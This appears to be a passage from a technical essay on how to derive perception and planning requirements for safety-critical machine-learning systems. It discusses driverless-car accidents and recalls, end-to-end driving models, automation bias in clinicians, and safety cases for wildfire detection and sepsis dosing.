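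The main weakness of injection is that a simulation covers only the error sequences someone tried, while a proof about a model covers every sequence the model permits. Trying 10 error sizes, 10 durations and 10 starting times in 100 scenarios takes 100,000 runs, and that covers only one error in one quantity. The injected errors also have to resemble those of the real detector. If an engineer adds random noise to each image separately, the controller may average it out, whereas a steady bias of the same size moves the car.

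### What the calculation requires

When engineers derive requirements by analysing or simulating the planner's real software, they do not have to remember every relevant planner rule, as they do in the top-down route. A rule such as waiting for five successive images affects the result even if nobody documented it. Engineers can also see which errors are harmless and avoid demanding accuracy that the vehicle does not need. If they analyse a simplified description of the planner, it may omit the rule, and the computed requirement will then be wrong in the same way as a guessed one.

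The methods also depend on a model of how the vehicle moves, so ice or worn tyres can invalidate the computed tolerance, as they can invalidate the reporting distance for the stop sign.

Scale is a harder limit. Păsăreanu and colleagues took 82 seconds to generate the assumption for TaxiNet with 303 possible outputs, but only 3 seconds with about half as many. Their calculation of confidence intervals did not get beyond four time steps in two hours. The case studies above each have one aircraft on a taxiway, one car in a lane or one person on a pavement, whereas a planner in a city may read a list of 20 objects. If each object had 303 possible descriptions, there would be more than 10⁴⁹ combinations, so engineers would have to group them or analyse a few dangerous situations separately.

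A change to the planner also invalidates the result. Suppose the makers of the lane-keeping car raise the maximum shift from 10 to 20 centimetres per step so that it returns to the centre faster. This improves the car when perception is correct, but it also makes the car follow gross errors faster. Starting 1.2 metres off centre, the car tolerates an error of 4 metres or more for only 4 images instead of 8. A detector that met the old requirement may fail the new one even if its own software is unchanged. Teams that update planners every few weeks would therefore need to automate the derivation and repeat it for each release.

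### Models without an interface

All of these methods require perception to pass a defined quantity to the planner. An end-to-end driving model has no such step, because a single network, or several trained together, turns camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands. The values passed between its layers have no agreed meaning and may change with every round of training. A requirement such as "the offset error is at most 2.0 metres" therefore cannot be applied if no part of the model outputs an offset.

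Some end-to-end models also output detected objects or lane markings, which developers can test. But the model might not use these outputs when it chooses a path. It may detect a pedestrian correctly and still drive towards them, so a recall requirement on the detections does not by itself limit the risk.

One solution is to state the requirement on the final output. For the lane-keeping car, the permitted commands are those that leave the car within 2.0 metres of the centre:

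|y − s| ≤ 2.0

This is simpler than a perception contract because the derivation no longer includes the controller. Testing is harder, however, because the developer can no longer test perception on images and the controller on numbers separately, and has to show that the whole model gives a safe command for every relevant scene. When a test fails, it is also harder to tell what to improve.

Another solution is to add a separate checker that can override the model. Suppose the checker makes its own estimate of the offset and blocks any outward movement once that estimate reaches 1.5 metres. The car moves at most 10 centimetres per step, so it stays within 2.0 metres as long as the checker never underestimates the offset by more than 0.4 metres. This is an ordinary perception requirement, which we can state because the checker reintroduces the interface. Blocking outward movement from 1.0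 metre would raise the allowed underestimate to 0.9 metres but cause more unnecessary interventions.

Developers have adopted versions of both ideas. In January 2026, Nvidia described its driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as an end-to-end model with a conventional software stack running in parallel as a safeguard. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that the company can train end to end but that still outputs explicit objects and road features, partly so that software can check the driving decisions. Neither description gives a numerical requirement for the checks, so outsiders cannot tell how much error the checks tolerate.

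The standards offer little guidance specific to these models. AMLAS does not extend to them. The UL 4600 safety case covers the whole vehicle and does not depend on an internal interface. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the "AI system" can be the entire driving function. When it is, the requirement allocated to it is almost the same as the vehicle's, and the model's developers must do nearly all the work of refining it. In January 2026, a working party approved the text of a UN regulation on automated driving systems. This text also sets requirements at the level of the vehicle and its manufacturer, who must present a safety case and operate a safety management system. None of these documents specifies how to divide a tolerable accident rate within a model that has no separate parts.

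## Accidents and recalls at the boundary between perception and planning

Official records of accidents and recalls sometimes describe what a planner received from perception and what the car then did. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and several makers of driverless taxis have filed such reports after collisions. The companies write these reports themselves and rarely include the requirements that a component had to meet, so every missing requirement identified below is inferred from the car's behaviour.

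In most of these cases the faulty step was prediction, which estimates where each detected object will be over the next few seconds. It lies between detecting objects and choosing a path. The example in SACE places it within perception, while the investigators of the Tempe accident described it under motion planning. If two teams place the boundary between perception and planning differently, both can omit a condition that prediction depends on from their requirements.

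### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's outputs from the recorded data.

| Seconds before impact | Class of the detected object | Predicted path |
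|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
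| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on its path |

An object's predicted path depended on its class. The software generally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the "goal" of travelling along that lane. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It normally also used an object's earlier positions, but whenever the class changed, it ignored them and treated the object as new. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

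At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner generated a path to pass the pedestrian on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds, that path was no longer possible. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay its designers had included to guard against false alarms and give the safety driver time to act. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The pedestrian's positions alone were enough to predict the danger. She was about 10 feet from the median when radar first detected her. After 1.7 seconds she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the median, so she was walking at roughly 5.8 feet per second. At that speed, she would reach about 42 feet in the 3.9 seconds remaining before impact, which would put her inside the car's lane (33 to 47 feet from the median). When she entered the left through lane, the car was still 74 metres (243 feet) away,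 and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the software's own braking limits (7 metres per second squared, building up at 5 metres per second cubed).

A requirement to report the position of every obstacle within 80 metres would not have exposed the problem, because radar detected the pedestrian at about 350 feet (107 metres) and the system tracked her until the impact. A recall requirement for pedestrians would have counted her as a miss, but such requirements allow some misses. Even if the classifier had recognised her half the time, the system would still have erased her tracking history whenever her classification changed. To predict her path, the system needed to keep that history through each change.

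That might not have been enough either, because the class stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact and the software still predicted travel along the left lane. About a second of sideways movement apparently did not override the goal. The goals rested on the domain assumption that cyclists and vehicles follow their lane and pedestrians cross at crosswalks, and no perception requirement can make that assumption true.

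Uber changed both prediction and braking after the crash. The new software used an object's earlier positions to predict its path even if the object's classification had changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road at any point. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking that could make a collision less severe but not prevent it, and kept Volvo's own emergency braking active. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But it also recognised the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres, so the simulation does not show which changes were necessary.

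### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software first detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out of a stop ahead. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed, but the software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

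The rear section was in full view. Perception probably measured its slowing correctly, though this is not documented. If so, better detection recall or more precise position estimates would not have prevented the collision. The software correctly assumed that the two sections moved as one vehicle, but it took the vehicle's speed from the section it could no longer observe.

Such an assumption can become dangerous within seconds. In an invented example, a car follows 10 metres behind a bus, both at 20 mph, and the bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it must start braking within about 2.2 seconds to avoid a collision. The planner may therefore rely on an estimate for a hidden section for only a small part of that time.

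Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023. The company updated the software two days after the collision, and the recall covered 300 systems.

The Waymo recall also followed a wrong prediction. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a shared turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup was in the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

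Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that the company's software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. In a public statement, Waymo (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the truck and the pickup. The software probably used the direction the pickup was facing to predict where it would go. For a vehicle moving at 30 mph, a 15-degree error in the predicted direction puts the predicted position about 3.5 metres too far to one side after one second. That is roughly the width of a lane, so a planner could treat a blocked lane as clear.

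A requirement on position or bounding-box overlap would not reveal this error, because the box can fit the pickup perfectly in every image. Prediction also needs the direction of travel, which for nearly all vehicles is the direction they face.

The second contact suggests that the failure was systematic. Waymo calls encounters with vehicles in this configuration exceptionally rare, and that rarity keeps the average failure rate low. But any car running the same software could make the same mistake when it came up behind such a vehicle. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January.

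### Timing and missing detections in later recalls

On 8 April 2025, a driverless Zoox taxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), when the taxi was travelling at more than 40 mph and another vehicle edged out of a driveway towards its lane, the taxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane. It then planned a path based on that prediction and could not respond in time when the vehicle stopped.

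The planner depended on the prediction's stated confidence being right and on any correction arriving while the taxi could still react. Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph, which is plausible because stopping distance grows rapidly with speed. With a half-second delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car needs 37 metres to stop from 30 mph and 62 metres from 40 mph. Zoox resumed driverless operation before it had a software fix, but only in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph. It released the fix on 16 and 17 April.

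Requiring confidence to be correct on average would not be enough. Suppose a model predicts 1,000 times, each time with 90% confidence, that a vehicle will pull out. In 900 cases the vehicle is moving normally, and 864 of these vehicles pull out. In the other 100 the vehicle is creeping forward, and only 36 pull out. In total, 900 of the 1,000 vehicles pull out, which matches the 90% confidence, but the model is wrong in 64% of the cases with a creeping vehicle.

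A month later, on 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stationary Zoox taxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The taxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that a taxi that was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. The planner apparently treated the lack of a detection as free space.

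This was also an ordinary perception failure. A coverage requirement that included people lying beside a stationary car might have led Zoox to find it in testing. But no detector finds everyone, so the planner should not have treated the space as free, especially when perception had just detected a person there. Zoox stopped all driverless operation and resumed on 21 May with new software on the affected vehicles.

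AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a news item that summarises the recall filing, describes a Waymo collision on 8 May 2026. An officer directing traffic by hand signalled the car to stop, and it stopped. Crossing traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. If this account is correct, the software treated the officer's disappearance from view as the end of the instruction. The recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

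Smoke can hide a scene in the same way. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a taxi that encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026, drove into the fire scene behind the smoke, and then braked hard. A list of detected objects can be the same whether the road is empty or hidden from the sensors, so the planner also needs an estimate of the sensors' current range.

Some recalls of the same period point to the planner instead. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car would have met a requirement to detect floods, but it may have lacked a rule for the planner, or an estimate of the water's depth on which the planner could base a decision. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD with weather-based controls and changes to its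 maps.

Waymo cars drove into motorway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, and the official cause does not settle whether perception or planning failed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this type of failure to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Seven of the cars had driven between cones that marked a closed lane. A detector can report every cone correctly without reporting that together they close a lane. Waymo's remedy improved recognition of construction zones and changed the priorities. It also made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the planner can respond before recognition is certain.

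### Requirements for five unstated reliances

The planners in these cases relied on five conditions that ordinary requirements on recall or position error do not cover. The requirements below would have covered them. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real team would have to calculate its own from its planner.

| What the planner relied on | Where it failed | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identity over time | Tempe, 2018 | When an object's class changes, its track keeps its identity and at least the last 3 seconds of positions and speeds |
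| One object per vehicle | San Francisco bus, 2023 | Visible parts of a vehicle form one object, and a measured change in the speed of any of them affects its predicted speed within 0.3 seconds, whatever the last known speed of hidden parts |
| Heading that matches motion | Phoenix, 2023 | Perception reports direction of travel separately from orientation, to within 5 degrees at speeds above 2 metres per second, including for vehicles moving sideways or backwards |
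| Timeliness | Las Vegas, 2025 | When another vehicle stops, the prediction reflects this within 0.3 seconds, and until then the planner keeps a path that is safe whether the vehicle stops or continues |
| No detection means free space | San Francisco scooter rider, 2025 | The output distinguishes occupied, observed-empty and unobserved space, and a place where perception last detected a person counts as occupied until the sensors have observed it empty |

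Only the heading requirement can be tested largely on separate moments, while the others must be tested on sequences. Testing the Tempe requirement, for instance, requires recordings in which an object's classification changes while the object keeps moving. Developers could also change the classification in existing recordings and check whether the predicted path stays the same.

Part of the timeliness requirement applies to the planner, because even a quick correction from perception is useless if the car has already committed to a path based on the wrong prediction. A contract between the two components would have to cover both how quickly perception corrects predictions and when the planner commits to a path.

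The requirements can also cause new errors. A tracker that always keeps an object's history may attach a parked car's history to a pedestrian who steps out from behind it, and then predict that she will stand still. The requirement on stable identity must therefore be paired with a limit on how often the tracker merges two objects.

The Zoox software dropped a person it no longer detected. A requirement to remember hidden objects would address that fault, but it would permit the Cruise fault, in which the software remembered a hidden bus section and treated it as still moving. The requirement would also have to state which motions remain possible. One second after disappearing from view, a bus section last seen at 20 mph may still be travelling at 20 mph, or at 9 mph if it has braked at 5 metres per second squared. A planner that allows for the whole range brakes earlier than one that uses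 the last known speed.

If a car must treat the space next to it as occupied until its sensors have observed that it is empty, the car could remain stationary indefinitely, because that space may lie in a blind spot. The makers would then need another sensor or a remote operator who can check. Similarly, the instruction to stop from the officer at the junction would have to remain in force until the officer withdraws it or the car has clearly observed that the officer has left. A fixed time limit would be simpler, but it could expire while the officer is still holding back traffic.

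### What developers report about unwritten requirements

Interviews with developers can help show whether teams leave such conditions unwritten. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues found that system requirements are difficult to break down into requirements for perception, which is consistent with the recalls. Using a scenario such as "follow a bus as it leaves a stop" instead does not solve this problem, because the perception team still does not know which properties of the bus the planner will use.

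Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, come closer to identifying what teams leave out. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers for about an hour each. They report 13 companies, but their participant list names only 11, including Volvo, Zenseact, Aptiv and Cruise. They use "requirements debt" to mean incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or outdated requirements that accumulate and make a system harder to develop further.

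They report that new functions such as trajectory forecasting bring implicit requirements on temporal accuracy, prediction confidence and reaction latency. Teams may not add these to the written requirements, in which case nobody defines acceptance criteria or tests for them. Confidence and latency match what went wrong in Las Vegas. The Cruise fault partly fits the pattern because it arrived with a software release, but the filing does not show whether Cruise revised any requirements for that release.

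The study identifies related problems when hardware or software changes. A new sensor changes the resolution, range or field of view on which other requirements depend, and teams do not always update all of those requirements. Frequent model updates can also outpace verification, so the documents describe an older version of the system.

The evidence for the finding on implicit requirements is thin. The accompanying quotation comes from a researcher, not a company engineer, and only lists a perception system's tasks: detection, recognition, tracking and prediction. The conclusion that teams leave the resulting requirements unwritten is Saeeda and Abraham's interpretation. The study's sixteen interviews in the Swedish car industry also cannot show how common the problem is. They make it more plausible that the recalled systems lacked such written requirements, but do not establish this for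 any of them.

### The case that these were ordinary design faults

A sceptic could accept these facts and still argue that the accidents show nothing special about learned components. Disregarding an object's history when its class changes is a design decision that a reviewer can question without knowing about neural networks. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco traffic. On this view, the companies needed to apply existing hazard analysis properly, and a new kind of perception requirement would have added little.

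The Tempe investigation supports this reading. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Their operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions, and Uber trained operators for it. The NTSB writes that such crossings "should be an anticipated safety risk" and concludes that Uber did not adequately manage a known kind of limitation in its system. Most of the NTSB's other findings concern missing layers of protection and poor oversight of the safety drivers. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians, an omission that a team could have noticed without analysing the interface between perception and prediction.

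The argument is weaker for the other cases. Any competent hazard analysis for a driverless taxi includes hitting the vehicle ahead, and Cruise and Waymo presumably included it in theirs. But the requirement to report direction of travel separately from orientation does not follow from that hazard alone. HAZOP could have led to this requirement if a team had applied its guide words to each value passed from tracking to prediction. For the Phoenix pickup, the team would have asked what happens if a vehicle's heading differs from its direction of travel. They could have asked this without foreseeing a pickup towed backwards, but they would have needed to know that prediction used the heading.

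Established methods could therefore probably have found these faults, as the sceptic argues. But they produce the missing requirements only when engineers apply them to the interface between perception and planning, which a separate analysis of the detector or the planner can easily leave out.

Ordinary design faults should also disappear once engineers correct them, but two of Waymo's recalls raise doubts about this. All its driverless vehicles had the construction-zone software by 29 June 2026, but AutoSpies counts eleven further incidents in closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo then stopped driving on motorways. An earlier recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its warning lights were still on. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school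 bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into that remedy in November 2026 because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the remedy was installed. The later incidents may have had different causes. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

Hindsight also makes the five requirements look more obvious than they were. An engineer who had studied only Tempe, the San Francisco bus and the Phoenix pickup might have written down stable identity, one object per vehicle and heading. That list would not have covered the scooter rider on the ground in 2025 or the hidden police officer in 2026. Recall reports tend to describe faults that have already caused an incident, so they cannot show how many other unstated assumptions current planners depend on. UL 4600's lists of pitfalls would be a suitable place to list the five requirements.

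## Requirements when a person acts on the output

The planners in the recalled cars acted on whatever the perception and prediction components produced. A doctor, pilot or fire-service dispatcher can doubt an output and do something else. Safety engineers treat this check as a barrier, a safeguard between an error and the harm it could cause, so they set less strict requirements for the model. Pai's braking alert had a lenient budget because the pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves.

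### How much a human check is worth

Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends drug doses, and a doctor approves each one. The hospital tolerates 2 harmful recommendations reaching patients in every 10,000. If the model makes harmful recommendations at a rate m and the doctor catches a share c of them, the rate that reaches patients is

r = m(1 − c)

If the tolerable number of harmful recommendations reaching patients is 2 in 10,000, and doctors catch 90% of those the model makes, the model may make 20 in 10,000. Automation bias lowers the share that doctors catch. If they come to trust the software and catch only 60%, 8 in 10,000 reach patients, four times the tolerable number.

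| Share the doctor catches | Harmful recommendations reaching patients, if the model makes 20 in 10,000 | Number the model may make in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 20 |
| 80% | 4 | 10 |
| 60% | 8 | 5 |
| 30% | 14 | 2.9 |

The higher the share of errors a check is expected to catch, the more a small drop in that share multiplies the errors it misses. If the share falls from 99% to 95%, five times as many errors get through.

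The formula also assumes that the doctors' catch rate stays the same when the model changes. Suppose 16 of the 20 harmful recommendations are obvious, such as a tenfold overdose, and doctors catch 99% of them. The other 4 look plausible, and doctors catch 54% of those, so the overall catch rate is 90%. The developers then retrain the model and eliminate all the obvious errors. The model's error rate falls by 80%, but the number of errors reaching patients only falls from 2.0 to 1.84 in 10,000. A team that still assumed a 90% catch rate would expect 0.4.

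Experiments suggest that automation bias can greatly reduce the credit a team should give a person for catching a component's errors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test images. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%. These figures don't show how accurate either group was without suggestions. If a team tested inexperienced readers only on correct suggestions and assumed they would catch 80% of errors, it would expect 20% of errors to get through when the actual figure was about 80%, four times as many.

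Training people to use AI may not eliminate automation bias. In a 2025 preprint, Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had received such training. All the doctors got diagnostic advice from a large language model, but for one group the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of six written cases. That group's mean diagnostic accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The trial was small, and the doctors had less information to check the advice against than they would have with a patient.

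Both experiments included far more errors than a deployed system should produce. Almost a third of the suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, whereas the hospital's doctors would see one harmful recommendation in 500. People who rarely see an error probably check less carefully, so the doctors could catch an even smaller share of errors than participants did in the experiments.

### What AMLAS and the NHS guidance ask for

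When a driver or clinician oversees a machine-learning component, AMLAS allows its requirements to be less strict, but reduces this allowance to account for automation bias. Hawkins and colleagues write that the description of a cancer-screening system's environment must record how closely an independent clinician scrutinises the output. The thresholds for true and false positives then depend on that scrutiny and on how well human experts perform the same task.

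This advice appears in notes and examples, which in AMLAS only clarify the required activities. A team could therefore complete every required activity without estimating how many errors the clinician would catch. The risk reduction credited to the clinician's check would be hidden in the allocated requirement, and the AMLAS argument rests on the assumption that this requirement is correct.

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, calls for full consideration of safety requirements on situational awareness, automation bias and how people and machines work together. It also identifies six points in the AMLAS process where healthcare professionals should contribute, from describing the clinical pathway to testing the integrated system.

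The guidance also covers "soft constraints", such as trust and interpretability, which developers may have to judge by largely qualitative criteria. NHS Digital recommends that engineers, clinicians and safety specialists agree on these constraints early, and allows developers to add them to the AMLAS argument alongside performance and robustness. A model that receives unfamiliar data should still be able to make a prediction or should raise a safety warning.

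The guidance does not explain how to measure automation bias or how much risk reduction to assume from a clinician's check. The requirement "The design shall take account of automation bias" is hard to test. A testable version might require clinicians, at their normal workload, to reject at least 90% of the harmful recommendations planted in a simulation. Showing this with 95% confidence takes at least 29 independent trials, and 29 is enough only if clinicians reject the harmful recommendation in every trial.

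The NHS guidance followed a comparison of AMLAS with industry practice. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as the second reader of mammograms. The other predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care, so that the company's own staff can coach them.

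Both manufacturers accepted that safety depends on the whole clinical pathway, but neither explicitly derived the model's requirements from system safety requirements. Instead, they inferred safety from performance metrics. The mammogram company told the researchers that "if the model is more accurate with its binary decision it is safer", though it added that safety as a whole involves more than metrics.

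The second company required no false negatives for extreme events such as deaths, and an area under the curve above 0.80. An area above 0.80 means that the model ranks a patient who will need unplanned care higher than one who won't more than four times in five. This requirement doesn't determine how many patients the coaches have to call each week, or how many of those calls are unnecessary.

Two companies are too few to represent the industry. The review was also not independent, because one of the people who wrote AMLAS and employees of two health-technology companies helped write it. The University of York says the review found that AMLAS aligns closely with actual practice. That summary is generous, because the step missing at both companies was deriving the safety requirements.

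### Wildfire alerts from orbit

According to the University of York, the ACTIONS project developed a wildfire alert for emergency services and a tool that maps burnt areas for commercial customers. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes the alert as a service from eight small satellites targeting Oregon. A neural network on board each satellite looks for fires in the images and sends down a short text with the location and time. The fire service then decides how to respond.

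The safety assessment identified two hazards: the services could miss an emergency or go to a false one. It led to four system safety requirements, three of which the project allocated partly to the ML component.

| System safety requirement | ML safety requirement |
|---|---|
| Locate an active fire to within 200 metres | The marked area extends less than 6 pixels beyond the real fire |
| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
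| Identify 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures | Find 95% of real fires that meet a published detection standard |
| Raise no more false alarms than the existing service, 52 a month | The same limit |

The 95% matches the performance of FIRMS, NASA's existing fire-information service, which misses 5% of fires. But the whole alert service and its ML component have the same limit, so there is no allowance for alerts lost in transmission. If the network finds exactly 95% of fires and 1 alert in 100 is lost, the service reports only 94%. The network missed at most 0.76% of fires in a simulated satellite pass, which leaves some margin, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that margin.

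Whether the system meets the three-hour limit depends partly on the ML component, because night-time images, weak fires and fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres are outside the network's scope. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues list these exclusions in their operating conditions, yet they conclude that the component doesn't contribute to meeting the limit. They keep it as a system-level requirement because it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how quickly the alert reaches the ground. But if a fire starts at 9 p.m., the network isn't required to find it before the early-morning images, which begin at 7 a.m., ten hours later. The three hours also run from the start of a fire, when it may still be too small to be within the network's scope. A dispatcher who knows only about the three-hour limit could take a night without alerts to mean that nothing is burning.

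Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues limit false alarms because they worry that frequent ones could divert crews from real fires, or lead operators to ignore genuine alerts or even switch the system off. They base the figure of 52 on FIRMS, which has about that many false detections among 5,000 across the United States in an average month, or about 1 in 100. The same number could be much more disruptive in Oregon alone. If the state had 200 fires in a month and the network found 190 of them, 52 false alarms would make up more than a fifth of all alerts. The derivation includes no evidence on how many false alarms dispatchers will tolerate.

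The test results are also hard to compare with the monthly limit of 52 false alarms, because they come from a single simulated pass. That pass produced 921 detections. The engineers inspected the images by eye and counted 0, 27 or 96 false alarms, depending on how strictly they judged doubtful pixels. They concluded that the system marginally missed the limit on the strictest count and met it on the other two. But two such passes in a month would exceed the limit even on the middle count.

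In a separate test, the network failed on every image of an urban area, mostly because of many false detections. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues say the safety case should document this as a limitation of use. Since each alert includes a location, software on the ground could also mark urban alerts as unreliable, so that dispatchers don't have to remember the limitation.

### Sudden changes of dose in sepsis treatment

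Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They normally change the vasopressor dose gradually, because a sudden change can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, began with a published model that recommends doses. The model was trained on hospital records by reinforcement learning, which searches for the actions that earn the highest reward, in this case mainly the patient's survival. Two safety engineers, two ML engineers and an intensive-care consultant examined the planned clinical workflow with a variant of HAZOP. One of the six hazards they found was a sudden change from one vasopressor dose to the next. They listed 19 possible causes, including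 that the model recommends such a change and the doctor accepts it out of automation bias.

From this hazard they derived the requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". They defined a sudden change as a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and counted the patients in a test set of 2,160 who would have had at least one such change.

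| Source of the doses | Patients with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded decisions | 60 (3%) |
| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) |

Nothing in the original model discouraged such jumps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and Lawton, 2020) had pointed out that these programs consider only the patient's current state. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a later research benchmark, gives the same warning about policies trained on it. The researchers added the relative change in dose to the modified model's inputs and penalized changes above 0.75 during training. This reduced the number of patients with a sudden change by 77.5%.

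Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met. But "close" has no numerical definition, and 170 patients is still nearly three times the doctors' 60. The 0.75 threshold also narrowly excludes another large jump. The model chooses among five dose levels, whose typical values are 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a jump between the lowest and the highest exceeds 0.75. A jump from 0.04 to 0.786 is a change of 0.746, so it is neither counted nor penalized. The modified model may have replaced some of the forbidden jumps with these, but readers can't check because the published results only distinguish changes above and below 0.75.

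A penalty discourages sudden changes but doesn't rule them out, so the doctor's check still matters. If doctors trusted the modified model more than the original, that could cancel out most of the improvement. If they followed 1 in 10 of the original model's sudden changes, about 76 patients would be affected, assuming one such change per patient. If they followed 4 in 10 of the modified model's, the number would be 68.

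Other researchers constrain the patient's condition instead of the dose. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a safety cost based on blood pressure, lactate, urine output and blood oxygen. For blood pressure, the cost begins when the mean exceeds 85. A sudden increase in dose therefore adds no cost until the pressure has risen too far, whereas a limit on dose changes applies before the patient receives the drug.

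### What operators rely on besides accuracy

These two derivations include a limit on false alarms per month and a limit on changes in dose, which an accuracy threshold alone would have missed. People who act on a model's output also depend on other properties. The requirements in the next table are illustrative.

| What the operator relies on | How an accurate model can fail | Possible requirement |
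|---|---|---|
| Alerts are worth checking | Real cases are rare, so most alerts are false | At least half of the alerts in each district and month are genuine |
| There is time to respond | The alert is correct but late | The alert arrives early enough for the operator to notice it, decide and act |
| Similar cases get similar answers | Two nearly identical patients get very different doses | A change in an input within its measurement error moves the dose by at most one level |
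| No alert means no problem | The system had no usable image, or has broken down | The system reports which areas it has examined and when |

A time requirement has to be realistic about the person's attention, which in Tempe was on a phone.

Consistent errors are easier to manage because operators learn where a model is weak. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and all 50 concern the 100 patients on dialysis. Once the doctors notice, they can decide those 100 cases without the model and avoid all its errors. If the 50 errors were scattered among all the patients, the accuracy would still be 95%, but the doctors would have to check all 1,000 recommendations. Clustered errors made the confirmation rule fail in the aircraft alert, but a person who can recognise the cluster can work around them.

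### Procedures and interfaces as an alternative

Procedures and interface design can meet some of these needs better than requirements on the model can. Ordinary software can compare each recommended dose with the previous one and prompt the doctor to confirm any large change. It would flag every change above the threshold, including those that remain after training with a penalty. A map of the areas the satellites have photographed also needs no machine learning.

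Jia and colleagues rely partly on a procedure in which the doctor chooses a dose before seeing the model's recommendation and then makes the final decision. This gives the doctor an independent opinion to compare with the recommendation, and it lets researchers measure how often the recommendation changes the doctor's mind. But they suggest dropping the initial decision once doctors trust the model. Automation bias is likely to be strongest then, and the hospital would lose its simplest way of measuring it.

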